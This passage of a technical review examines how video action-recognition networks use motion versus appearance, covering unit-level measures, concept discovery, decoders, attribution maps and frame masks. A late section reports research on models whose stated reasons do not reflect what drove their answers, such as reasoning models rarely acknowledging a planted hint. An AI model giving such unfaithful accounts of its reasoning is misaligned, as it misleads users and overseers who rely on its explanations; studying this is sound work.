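If a unit responds to three clips with 2, 4 and 6, and to the restyled versions with 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1. Every response has halved, but the clips keep the same order and relative spacing. Kowal and colleagues use the correlation as a lower bound on the information that the two sets of responses share. This assumes that the responses follow a bell curve.

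A unit passes if its correlation is above 0.5. The two results together determine its class. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Passes with a new style | Passes with shuffled frames | Class | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Static | A unit that responds to green grass |
| Yes | No | Dynamic | A unit that responds to leftward movement |
| Yes | Yes | Joint | A unit that responds to the outline of a violin |
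| No | No | Residual | A unit that responds to flickering colours |

### How to read the percentages

Kowal and colleagues also give each layer a static and a dynamic score, which they report as percentages of units. They do not get these percentages by counting the units in the table. They combine the layer's correlation for static pairs, $S_s$, with its correlation for dynamic pairs, $S_d$, and add a third value of 1 for pairs of identical videos. The dynamic share is

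$$\frac{e^{S_d}}{e^{S_s}+e^{S_d}+e^{1}}$$

The published formula sums the correlations of all units, but the intended quantity must be their average, because a sum would give identical pairs a value equal to the number of units instead of 1.

If the correlations lie between 0 and 1, this formula restricts the dynamic share to a narrow range, from about 16% to about 42%. A layer whose responses had nothing in common after restyling would still count as having at least 16% dynamic units. The correlations are easier to interpret, and they can be recovered from the published shares because the three shares add up to 100%. The table gives the recovered correlations for the last layer of SlowOnly and FastOnly, the two pathways of SlowFast trained as separate networks. The second set of figures for Something-Something comes from a longer version of the study, Kowal, Siam and colleagues' *Quantifying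 and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022).

| Training data | Network | Dynamic share | Static share | Correlation after restyling | Correlation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | SlowOnly | 21.4% | 38.4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Kinetics | FastOnly | 27.3% | 30.9% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Diving48 | SlowOnly | 23.1% | 34.0% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Diving48 | FastOnly | 23.8% | 27.3% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
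| Something-Something, first version | SlowOnly | 28.2% | 30.7% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Something-Something, first version | FastOnly | 31.6% | 21.9% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Something-Something, longer version | SlowOnly | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Something-Something, longer version | FastOnly | 28.5% | 23.0% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The features of a SlowOnly network trained on Kinetics barely changed when the frames were out of order, but changed a great deal when the colours and textures were altered. Kowal and colleagues call such a network biased toward static information.

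That label depends on how severe the two alterations are. Shuffling eight frames may be a mild change and redrawing the whole clip a drastic one, and a gentler style would raise every network's dynamic score. Comparing networks given the same pairs is therefore more reliable than calling any one of them static.

### Architectures and layers

Most of the 3D convolutional networks trained on Kinetics, including I3D and SlowOnly, had about the same dynamic share as C2D, whose filters cover one frame at a time. Kowal and colleagues conclude that these networks do not capture complex dynamics well. The dynamic share in these networks changed little from one stage to the next. In the two video transformers, MViT and TimeSformer, it rose until about halfway through the layers, then levelled off or fell slightly.

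The fast pathway of SlowFast contained many units that passed only the restyling test, and a good number of them still did at a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The single-pathway networks, including both transformers, had almost only static and joint units. Connections from the fast pathway also raised the dynamic share of the slow one, by 3.3 percentage points as early as the second of five stages. That is about an eighth of the measure's effective range, which runs from 16% to 42%.

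The fast pathway had more dynamic units when it was trained together with the slow pathway than when it was trained alone. This is probably because the slow pathway handled appearance, so the fast pathway didn't have to learn as many appearance cues.

### Diving48 and Something-Something

Diving48 was made to test motion, but Kowal and colleagues conclude that it doesn't do so as intended and that Something-Something is a better test. Their layer scores support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. In the longer version of the study, SlowOnly has almost the same dynamic share on Diving48, Something-Something and Kinetics. The datasets differ more in how much shuffling changes the features, and by that measure Diving48 lies between Kinetics and Something-Something for both networks.

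Even this ranking is uncertain, because the researchers tested each network on clips like those it had trained on. They tested the networks trained on Kinetics on ActivityNet, a similar dataset. A correlation measures agreement relative to how much a unit's responses vary between clips. Dives look much alike, so the responses may vary little, and a small disturbance can then greatly weaken the correlation. This could also explain why training on Diving48 produced residual units, which Kowal and colleagues attribute to unknown factors beyond static and dynamic information.

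To get more direct evidence, the researchers trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames and compared their accuracy with that of normally trained copies. The networks kept most of their accuracy on Diving48 and Kinetics but lost considerably more on Something-Something. So frame order contributed little to their accuracy on Diving48. But both networks took their frames from a stretch of 64, and the average dive lasts 160 frames. Order might contribute more if a network were given frames from the whole dive.

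### Shapes that survive a new style

Ilic and colleagues object that each frame of a restyled video still contains static information. A violinist redrawn in another style has different colours but the same outline, so a unit that detects the outline will respond to both versions. The method then counts the unit as encoding dynamic information, although the unit needs only one frame to detect the outline. Richard Wildes co-wrote both this critique and the paper by Kowal and colleagues that it criticises. In the longer version of their paper, Kowal and colleagues accept that shape is a confounder and say that static and dynamic information cannot be completely separated.

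The problem affects some of the results more than others. An outline detector also passes the shuffling test, so it counts as a joint unit and raises the layer's dynamic score. It can't count as a dynamic unit, because dynamic units must fail that test. The many dynamic units in the fast pathway are therefore fairly good evidence of sensitivity to order or continuity, but a layer's dynamic score, or a large number of joint units, may reflect only shape.

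Restyling can also make units look less dynamic than they are. If the new style flickers from frame to frame, a motion detector will respond to changes unrelated to the action. Kowal and colleagues chose a program that produces less flicker than restyling each frame separately.

### Removing units to see whether they matter

A unit can encode motion without affecting the predicted label. To test whether units that encode motion affect predictions, Kowal and colleagues set units in the last layer of a SlowFast network to zero and measured its accuracy on Something-Something. Removing the most dynamic 70% of units lowered accuracy by 5% more than removing the most static 70%. If the 70% refers to all units in the layer, the two sets share at least 40% of the layer, which would make any difference between them look smaller.

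The same experiment on a different task shows that the labels can be misleading. MATNet, a network that marks the moving object in a video, receives both a frame and optical flow. The researchers tested it on videos of camouflaged animals, which are hard to see unless they move. Removing the most static 40% of units in one of its later layers reduced its score to zero. An ordinary appearance detector should be of little use on these videos, so the "static" units must do something else as well. They may respond to the animal's outline once optical flow has revealed it.

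Kowal and colleagues also used their measure during training, in a method called StaticDropout. It repeatedly switches off units whose responses change little when a clip is shuffled, which forces the network to use others. In a 50-layer 3D network trained on Something-Something, dynamic units rose from 10.7% to 56.9% of all static and dynamic units, but accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 55.2%. A stronger setting raised the share to 80.0% and lowered accuracy to 54.0%. The share of dynamic units is therefore a poor indicator of how well a network recognises actions. Part of the increase in dynamic units is built in, because the method selects units by one of the two correlations used to classify them as static or dynamic. But the networks also became worse at labelling shuffled clips, so their outputs changed too.

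### Images that a unit responds to most

The correlations show what a unit tolerates but not what it detects. Activation maximisation addresses the second question. A program starts from an arbitrary input $x$, calculates how each pixel should change to increase the response $a(x)$ of one unit, changes the pixels slightly and repeats this many times. Without a further constraint, the result usually looks like noise, so the program maximises

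$$a(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or frames and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

*What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (Feichtenhofer, 2018) applied this to two-stream networks, generating both a picture and a flow field for each unit. One unit in the last convolutional layer, where the network combines the two streams, responded most strongly to an appearance and a motion pattern that together suggest billiards, although the network was not explicitly trained to detect billiards at that layer. The later journal version, *Deep Insights into Convolutional Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues, 2020), describes local detectors for both appearance and moving objects, which together form a representation spread over many units.

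These images show that two-stream networks can learn units that respond to motion as well as appearance. They don't show how much each contributes on a real clip. The input that maximises a unit's response contains both patterns, but the unit could respond almost as strongly to a still green table. Measuring its response to each pattern separately would show whether it does. A strong penalty on changes between frames also favours slow movements in the images, even if the unit responds equally well to fast ones. Feichtenhofer writes only that the unit could support the recognition of billiards.

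### Concepts in video transformers

Single units may be the wrong thing to study if a network spreads a feature over many of them. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, looked for larger patterns that they call concepts. Their program divides each video into regions that extend over space and time, grouping positions where a layer's features are similar. It then groups similar regions from 30 videos, and each group is a concept. The researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but they have to name them by looking at the highlighted regions.

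Researchers studied four models, including VideoMAE, a transformer trained first to fill in hidden parts of videos and then to label the actions in the Something-Something dataset. For "dropping something into something", VideoMAE's most important concept highlighted the object until it fell, and then the object together with its container. The second most important concept highlighted only the container. In all four models, early layers mostly encoded position, and middle layers tracked individual objects. Three of the models also had concepts that tracked hands. Late layers contained concepts related to events, except in InternVideo, which had learned mainly from still images.

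To check which concepts matter, the researchers blanked out the regions they cover and measured the loss of accuracy. Blanking out one concept has little effect in a transformer, because other parts carry similar information. They therefore blanked out large random sets of concepts 4,000 times and gave each concept a score:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k:\,c_i\in C_k}(D_0-D_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of rounds, $D_0$ is the performance of the intact model, and $D_k$ is its performance in round $k$, when the set $C_k$ is missing. The sum covers only rounds in which $C_k$ contains concept $c_i$.

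Removing concepts in order of importance supported the ranking. For VideoMAE, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.094 when the most important concepts were removed first and 0.625 when the least important were. A simpler method, which used random crops and removed one concept at a time, gave 0.240 and 0.300, so it separated important from unimportant concepts much less well. They also ranked VideoMAE's attention heads, the parallel parts of each layer, by their importance for six classes of spilling. Removing the least important third raised accuracy on those classes from 37.1% to 41.4%.

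The evidence that different models share concepts is weaker. The researchers found 40 sets of matching concepts, each with one concept from every model. The regions in these sets overlapped by 17.1% on average, compared with 0.6% for all possible combinations. But the researchers had kept only sets with more than 15% overlap, so the average had to be far above 0.6%.

None of these checks separates motion from appearance. The program groups positions with similar features, and a red cup has similar features in every frame, so a concept can follow the cup through a video without tracking motion. Even the dropping concept could arise if the network doesn't measure movement, because a cup in a hand and a cup in a box look different in a still. Kowal and colleagues show where in the video the important information is. Repeating their analysis on shuffled or frozen clips would help show whether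 the concepts depend on movement.

### What decoders can read from frozen features

Another way to test for motion information is to train a decoder, a small program that predicts some property of a video from a network's features, while keeping the network frozen. If the decoder can predict the direction of motion, for instance, the features contain information about direction, though the network may not use it.

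A decoder's success can be weak evidence about what a network encodes. In the three-pixel clips from the first section, the dot's starting position reveals its direction, so a decoder could identify the direction every time from the raw pixels of the first frame, without a network.

*V-JEPA-LM* found this problem in real features. It trained linear decoders on four frozen models. SigLIP is an image model trained to match pictures with captions, and ViCLIP is a video model trained similarly. VideoMAE was trained to fill in hidden pixels, and V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, to predict the features of hidden regions.

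| What the decoder predicts | SigLIP | ViCLIP | VideoMAE | V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | 65.3% | 56.9% | 65.1% | 80.8% |
| Speed | 73.5% | 70.3% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| Direction of motion | 97.4% | 97.5% | 95.7% | 98.8% |

All four networks seem to encode the direction of motion almost perfectly, but the object's position at the first time step was enough to predict it. V-JEPA did best in the other two rows, which are more informative. On a three-way choice between speed ratios, it scored 86.7%, while SigLIP scored 36.4%, close to chance. ViCLIP relates all the frames to one another through attention, yet its features encoded less about the direction of time than those of an image model. This suggests that a network able to compare frames will not necessarily learn to do so from captions.

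SigLIP's 65.3% also shows what a decoder can add, because the model describes each frame separately and any comparison between frames must happen in the decoder. *Probing the Latent World*, a 2026 study of V-JEPA 2, calls a related difficulty the attribution problem. When researchers train a component to interpret a model's features, they cannot cleanly separate what the model encoded from what the component learned. A simpler decoder reduces this problem but may miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

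*V-JEPA 2* reports that its frozen features beat those of leading image models, including DINOv2 and SigLIP2, on motion tasks and are competitive on appearance tasks. This is good evidence that the features contain more usable information about changes across frames, but it doesn't show whether a classifier built on them relies more on motion than on appearance when a clip also contains an object that suggests the action.

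*What, Where, and How* (2026) trains decoders on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Their tasks include 15 yes-or-no questions about whether the camera moves, turns or zooms. Camera motion is a useful test because a single frame rarely reveals it, but a network can encode camera motion well and still miss how a person in the scene moves.

### Comparisons with the macaque brain

Decoders also work on brain recordings, so networks can be compared directly with animals. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two monkeys. IT is best known for recognising objects, but earlier work co-authored by Kar found that its neurons also encode how an object moves. The monkeys kept their eyes on one point while watching 18-frame videos, each lasting 300 milliseconds.

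The first comparison tested how well the features of different networks predict the neurons' responses. Image networks applied to each frame predicted early responses well, about 90 to 180 milliseconds in, but did much worse on late ones, at about 480 to 570 milliseconds. Networks trained on video were modestly better in the late period. Networks that feed their own activity back into later steps did no better than the image networks. If the times count from the start of the video, the late period begins 180 milliseconds after the video ends. The late responses may then partly reflect the video's disappearance or activity that outlasts it, so the video networks' better predictions need not mean that they process motion as IT does.

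In the second comparison, which is more relevant to motion, Dunnhofer and colleagues trained decoders to predict an object's direction of motion from either the late responses of 83 neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex or the features of a network. They trained the decoders only on natural videos, then tested them on appearance-free versions, in which noise follows the object's movement. On natural videos, decoding was more accurate from video networks than from image networks. On the appearance-free versions, decoding from IT remained robust, while decoding from video networks fell to chance.

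This zero-shot test evaluates the decoder as well as the network. A decoder trained on natural videos may rely on features that combine motion with texture, and those features change when the texture does. The networks could still contain information about the noise's direction in some other form, which a decoder trained on noise videos might detect. However, the IT decoder still decoded direction after the same change. This shows that IT represents direction in a similar way with and without normal appearance, and that the tested networks do not.

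The result does not establish how IT does this. The decoder was an LSTM, which can combine responses from different moments. On natural videos, it could compute direction from an object's successive positions. In the noise, movement reveals the object's outline, so neurons that respond to form from motion would again provide a position at each moment. The decoder could therefore succeed even if no IT neurons measure direction. The networks may have failed because they find moving things by matching textures, as the optical flow models that failed on random dots probably do.

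Dunnhofer and colleagues propose that future networks should have to reproduce properties of IT responses, such as how quickly they change and how many neurons encode both an object's identity and its movement. It is unclear whether this would improve action recognition, because the decoders in their study read only the direction in which an object moves. Telling a push-up from a pull-up requires information about how several body parts move relative to one another, and a population of neurons could represent direction very well without representing these relative movements.

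## Why individual errors are hard to explain

Measurements of whole layers describe a network's behaviour over many clips, but they don't explain why it mislabelled a particular one. *Interpreting video features* (Mänttäri, Broomé et al., 2020) examines some individual errors. In one clip, somebody lifts a transparent ruler off a tiled floor. The correct label is "moving something up", but I3D predicted "taking one of many similar things on the table". A heat map of the pixels that contributed to this prediction highlighted two lines on the floor, and the paper suggests that they resembled the ruler's outline. This explanation is plausible but untested, and could be tested by erasing the lines and running the network again.

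Some apparent errors need no such explanation, because the network's label is as correct as the official one. In another clip, two objects move closer together until they touch. I3D labelled it as a collision, while the official label covers only the objects moving closer.

### How programs compute attribution maps

An attribution map is a heat map of the pixels or frames that an explanation method credits for a model's output. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the score for a label would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM, one of the most used, does this for the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ijt}$ be the response of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and time $t$, and $F^c$ the score for label $c$. The heat is

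$$L^c_{ijt}=\max\left(0,\sum_k w^c_{kt}A^k_{ijt}\right),\qquad w^c_{kt}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F^c}{\partial A^k_{ijt}}$$

where $Z$ is a normalising constant. A filter gets a large weight if a stronger response would raise the score. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the video.

Occlusion-based methods grey out or blur part of the clip, run the network again and record how far the score falls. Newer versions learn a mask that either hides as little of the clip as possible while lowering the score the most, or leaves as little visible as possible while keeping the score high.

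Both kinds of map show where the evidence is but not what kind it is. Heat on a moving arm could come from a network that measures the arm's motion or from one that recognises its shape. The three-pixel clips from the first section show that this ambiguity can be complete. The sum $R$ detects rightward movement, while another score, $P$, ignores order and adds up the brightness of all the pixels, counting the middle position twice.

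| Score | Clip A (dot moves right) | Clip B (dot moves left) | Loss in clip A if the dot is missing from frame 1 | From frame 2 | From frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $P$ | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

$R$ and $P$ have identical occlusion maps for clip A, although $R$ depends on motion and $P$ does not. A gradient map gives the same values if the program multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Telling $R$ and $P$ apart requires a different clip, such as clip B.

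### Dividing a map into spatial and temporal parts

In *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019), Hiley's group first tried to subtract the static part of the map. They used deep Taylor decomposition, which passes a label's score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They made one map for the whole clip and another for each frame, with the frame repeated to fill the clip. They interpreted the difference as the relevance of motion.

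A later paper by Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, criticises this method. The subtraction can leave negative relevance, so it doesn't divide the map cleanly. Repeated frames are also unlike anything in the training data, which is the same problem that distorted C3D's results on frozen clips.

Their second method, selective relevance, uses only the original map. It measures how quickly the heat at each pixel changes over time and keeps only the heat where this change exceeds four standard deviations. A tree that waves in the background without affecting the label has no heat in any frame, so the method excludes it.

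Selective relevance was applied to C3D on 1,010 UCF101 videos. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a finer, pixel-level map.

| Map | Heated pixels that move, before filtering | After filtering | Heated area that remains | Total heat that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 27.8% | 41.1% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.2% | 36.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.9% | 45.8% | 41.9% | 36.9% |

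Hiley and colleagues conclude that C3D is heavily biased towards context, because about 90% or more of the heat in the first two maps is stable over time. But the threshold produces much of this result. In any set of numbers, at most one in 16 can lie four or more standard deviations from the mean, so the threshold must remove most of a map that spreads over most of the clip. Grad-CAM's heat also had few opportunities to change, because C3D's last convolutional layer divides the 16 frames into only two time steps.

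Maps of the same network also differ. The highlighted areas of the deep Taylor map and the finer pixel map overlapped by only 2.8%. Even a perfect map would not solve the problem, because selective relevance takes only the map as input and would give the same result for $R$ and $P$. If a violinist sways, the highlighted area moves with the violin even when the network responds only to the violin's shape.

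### Masks that freeze or reverse frames

Mänttäri and colleagues altered the clip instead of the map. Their program learns a number $m_t$ between 0 and 1 for each frame, where 0 leaves the frame unchanged and 1 replaces it with the one before. With a mask of 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the network receives frames 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5. Over 300 steps, the program adjusts the mask to make this sum as small as possible:

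$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\sum_t |m_t|+\lambda_2\sum_t |m_{t+1}-m_t|^{\beta}+F_c$$

The first term favours short masks, the second favours unbroken ones, and $F_c$ is the score for the label on the altered clip. The result is a short stretch of frames that greatly lowers the score when frozen. The researchers also reversed the frames in that stretch.

They compared I3D with a convolutional LSTM, an LSTM that keeps the layout of the image. On 1,575 Something-Something clips, the mask covered an average of 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the LSTM. They infer that I3D responds to shorter events than the LSTM does. The table gives I3D's scores for four individual clips.

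| Clip | Original | Stretch frozen | Stretch reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving two things apart | 0.994 | 0.083 | 0.856 |
| Moving two things past each other | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.414 |
| Moving something up | 0.804 | 0.016 | 0.667 |
| Turning the camera upwards | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Freezing alone can't separate motion from appearance, because the frames it replaces may have shown a decisive pose. Reversal keeps those frames but changes their order. In the camera clip, I3D's output depended on that order. In "moving something up", it depended on something in the stretch, but much less on the order of the frames there. The frames outside the stretch may still have shown where the object started and ended. Direction did affect I3D's performance across the dataset, where reversing whole clips lowered its F1 score from 0.43 to 0.09 (1 is perfect).

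*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) learns two masks together for networks that predict a verb and a noun separately. One mask keeps selected pixels sharp and blurs the rest. The other keeps some of eight frames and replaces the others with the nearest kept frame. On EPIC-Kitchens clips, removing the frames selected by the second mask changed TSM's predicted verb in 62% of cases, compared with about 20% when the frames were selected by the older methods.

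Vasu and colleagues call the second mask a motion mask, but a frame can also matter because of an object it shows. The masks are also not cleanly separated during learning. The researchers measured the influence of both scores on the frame mask and found that the noun score's was at least as strong as the verb score's.

The most useful result from Vasu and colleagues concerns the label "wash". The mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, yet TSM remained about 90% confident, so a sink or wet hands may be enough for TSM to predict it. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to check by altering the clips.

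### Whether the maps are faithful to the network

A map is faithful if the places it highlights affect the network's output. The usual test deletes parts of the clip, starting with the most strongly highlighted, then restores them to an empty clip in the same order. If the map is faithful, the network's score falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during restoration.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) reports such tests on VideoMamba, a network that processes patches one after another and stores information from them in a running state. The table shows the area under the restoring curve minus the area under the deleting curve, so higher is better. READ is the paper's own method. Layer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real clip, and MambaLRP passes the score backwards through the network.

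| Method | Frames, Something-Something | Frames, Kinetics | Places, Something-Something | Places, Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.031 | −0.029 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.281 | 0.241 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.205 | 0.236 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.451 | 0.536 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.364 | 0.433 |

Every method beat a random order, so the maps contain information about the network. The methods were much better at ranking places than frames, perhaps because neighbouring frames are so similar that deleting one has little effect.

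The frame rankings also systematically favoured the first frame. In 300 Kinetics clips, Layer-CAM put the most heat on it 86.7% of the time, MambaLRP 67.0% and READ 28.0%, compared with 6.2% by chance. This may be because VideoMamba's backward pass over the clip processes the first frame last, just before the classifier takes its result. The network may also really give that frame extra weight. A user could easily mistake the effect for evidence that the decisive movement comes at the start. On Kinetics, READ favoured the first frame far less often than MambaLRP but scored only slightly better on frames.

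Deletion also makes the clip unlike those the network was trained on. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) studies networks that find where actions start and end. It replaces the deleted parts with features from other videos that don't contain the action. In these tests, Integrated Gradients was less faithful on every measure than a method that averages over random orders.

A faithful map can still leave it unclear whether a network relied on motion or on shape. The occlusion maps for $R$ and $P$ are identical, even though both are perfectly faithful.

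### Basketball shots with and without appearance

*Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* combines heat maps with stronger tests. It uses clips of 4,583 free throws by 120 professional players, with the players cut out from their backgrounds. When networks learned to identify the player from these clips, the heat maps highlighted the jersey and face throughout the shot. When networks learned from silhouettes instead, the highlighted area moved from the back and legs to the arms as the shot developed.

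The paper then tested the networks on clips in which each player wore a different jersey from the ones in training.

| Network | Input | Random split of clips | Different jerseys |
|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2 | Full appearance | 98.6% | 5.3% |
| MViTv2 | Silhouette | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Full appearance | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Silhouette | 95.5% | 84.4% |
| UniFormerV2 | Full appearance | 97.5% | 22.9% |
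| UniFormerV2 | Silhouette | 95.7% | 88.8% |

The heat maps suggested which cues to test but could not show how much each one mattered. Accuracy collapsed when players changed jerseys, even though their faces stayed the same, which suggests that the jersey was the main cue. Networks with the same architectures learned to identify players from silhouettes, so the clips contained enough other information to do so. The full-appearance networks also had this information but relied on it too little to cope with a new jersey.

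Silhouettes still show body shape and pose, so the networks' success on them doesn't prove that the networks used motion. Shuffling the frames in both training and testing gives better evidence. With shuffling, VideoMAEv2's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 43.8% on silhouettes, but only from 98.0% to 96.9% on full-appearance clips.

The evidence is weaker for the action task, which was to tell three-pointers from free throws. The heat maps followed the shooting movement, and the paper concludes that the network used motion, but it reports no silhouette or shuffling test for this task. The network could instead have recognised the pose of the arm at release. The paper treats heat maps as support for a diagnosis, not as proof.

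### A "swipe left" labelled "swipe right"

Suppose a gesture recogniser labels a clip of a leftward swipe "swipe right". There are at least four possible explanations:

- The network ignores the order of the frames, and a swipe in either direction shows the same hand positions.
- The network receives too few frames. It may miss a quick swipe and catch only the hand returning to the right.
- The training program flipped clips from left to right at random but kept their labels, so many clips labelled "swipe left" showed a rightward swipe.
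- The background resembles the rooms in which people performed "swipe right" in the training data.

The basketball study also flipped its training clips at random, which did no harm there because a mirrored player is still the same player.

A heat map would help little here. Heat on the wall would favour the background explanation, but heat on the hand would fit the other three equally well. Altered clips can distinguish between any two of the four explanations.

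| Rival explanations | Altered clip | Result if the first is right | Result if the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order ignored or too few frames | The swipe alone with many frames, played forwards and backwards | Same label both times | "Swipe left" forwards, "swipe right" backwards |
| Order ignored or flipped training clips | A "swipe up" clip, played forwards and backwards | Same label both times | "Swipe up" becomes "swipe down" |
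| Order ignored or background | The same person in front of a background from "swipe left" clips | Still "swipe right" | "Swipe left" |
| Too few frames or flipped training clips | The swipe alone with many frames | "Swipe left" | The two labels stay almost tied |
| Too few frames or background | The swipe alone with many frames, in front of the same background | "Swipe left" | Still "swipe right" |
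| Flipped training clips or background | The same person in front of a background from "swipe left" clips | The two labels stay almost tied | "Swipe left" |

The "swipe up" test works because flipping a clip from left to right doesn't swap up and down. A network trained on flipped clips can therefore still learn to use the order of the frames to recognize vertical swipes.

A network might score a clip 0.51 for "swipe right" and 0.47 for "swipe left". Adding frames only changes the scores to 0.50 and 0.48, so too few frames is an unlikely cause. Changing the background hardly affects them either. But when a "swipe up" clip is played backwards, the network labels it "swipe down" with high confidence, so it does use frame order. The best remaining explanation is that some training clips were flipped without swapping their labels. The training code would show whether this happened. If it did,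 retraining with the correct labels should remove the error. The mistake would then have nothing to do with static bias, even though confusing left and right looks like a failure to use motion.

A network that ignores frame order has to distinguish the two labels in some other way and may use the background, so the same error can result from both ignoring order and relying on the background. When two scores are almost tied, a tiny change in the clip can also change which is higher. Repeating each test on several swipes would show whether a change of label is more than chance.

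### Reasons that a language model gives

When asked why it labeled a clip "swipe left", a multimodal language model may generate the explanation that the hand moved from right to left. This explanation is further output from the model, and it could sound plausible even if the label was based on the background.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested stated reasons of a kind that is easy to check. They trained small models to write out reasoning steps and cite a box and a time span in the video for each step. They then blacked out the cited boxes and counted how many correct answers became wrong. For comparison, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

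| Videos | What they blacked out | Correct answers lost | Lost with boxes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (animated collisions) | Cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA (real scenes) | Cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA | The cited people and objects, in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On NExT-QA, the models' answers hardly depended on the boxes they cited, although an object detector confirmed that these boxes were in the right place far more often than random boxes were. The models had learned to cite only two frames, while the people and objects were visible in about 14 of 16. A model could therefore have ignored the cited box, or used it and found the same content in another frame when the box was missing. Removing the people and objects from every frame had a larger effect, which shows that they mattered but not whether the models relied on their shape or their movement.

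The reasons a model gives for its label can also describe things that did not happen in the video. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) reports that video models often produce logically sound reasoning based on invented visual details. Even when a model describes the movement accurately, it may have based its label on something else.

Tests on text models avoid this problem by planting a cue whose influence they can measure. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) added hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to questions. When the hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence only 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that most such tests plant one known cue. It instead checks explanations of ordinary answers by changing the prompt.

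The same method would work for video. An experimenter could put the person who swipes left in front of different backgrounds and prompt the model for a label and a reason each time. If the label changes with the background but the stated reason is always the movement of the hand, that reason is wrong.

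## Whether training data or architecture causes the reliance on appearance

The networks that identified basketball players by their jerseys had the same architectures as those that identified them from silhouettes, and differed only in their training clips. This suggests that the data causes the reliance on appearance, but some architectures may still favour appearance more than others when both appearance and motion cues are available. Researchers have tested this by changing the training or the network and measuring the effect on the reliance.

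### Videos in which motion and appearance vary independently

In *Are 3D convolutional networks inherently biased towards appearance?*, Byvshev, Xiao and Mettes (2022) examined whether these networks favour appearance by design or because motion matters too little in their training videos. To separate the two explanations, they made two synthetic datasets in which motion and appearance are decoupled. Suppose four shapes each make the same four movements, and all 16 combinations are equally common. A network that relied on shape to name the movement would be right only 25% of the time.

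They also developed measures of how much a trained network depends on motion, both for whole layers and for single filters. A simplified example shows how a filter can depend on motion to different degrees. Let $W_t$ be the part of a filter that applies to frame $t$, and $\bar W$ the average of these parts:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_t\lVert W_t-\bar W\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert W_t\rVert^2}$$

A freshly inflated filter has the same weights for every frame, so $\rho=0$. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 responds only to change between frames, so $\rho=1$. A filter with the weights 1, 1 and 0 has $\rho=⅓$.

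Byvshev and colleagues found that networks trained on the most common video collections were biased towards appearance throughout, especially in their final layers. Networks trained on the synthetic videos adapted to varying degrees of dependence on motion. Byvshev and colleagues conclude that the architecture is not inherently biased towards appearance.

This is good evidence that 3D networks can learn to use motion when the task requires it. They could still rely on appearance rather than motion when either cue is enough, as is usually the case on Kinetics. Detecting this would require training videos in which both cues predict the label and test videos in which they indicate different labels.

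Architecture seems to have some influence. *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* trained several kinds of network on simple videos whose content only emerges over time, then changed the videos' appearance. Convolutional recurrent networks and attention-based networks handled the change better than 3D convolutional networks. On altered versions of Diving48, the recurrent networks depended less on texture than the other two kinds. Kowal and colleagues found many dynamic units in SlowFast's fast pathway, which also suggests that design has an effect. However, *SemanticMoments* (2026) argues that two-stream networks, I3D and SlowFast still inherited the bias of their datasets, because their shared training objective undermined designs meant to separate motion from appearance.

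### Penalising information about the scene

In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019), Choi and colleagues tried to remove scene information from a network's features during training. An extra output layer predicts the kind of place from the features that the network uses to label the action. Training makes this layer as accurate as possible, while it changes the features to make the layer fail. If $L_a$ is the error on the action and $L_s$ the error on the scene, the features are adjusted to minimise

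$$L_a-\beta L_s$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also masks the people in some clips and discourages the network from labelling those clips confidently.

Predicting the action can conflict with hiding the scene. If every swimming clip shows water and no other clip does, a correct action label reveals whether the clip shows water, so the network can't predict the action perfectly and hide the scene completely.

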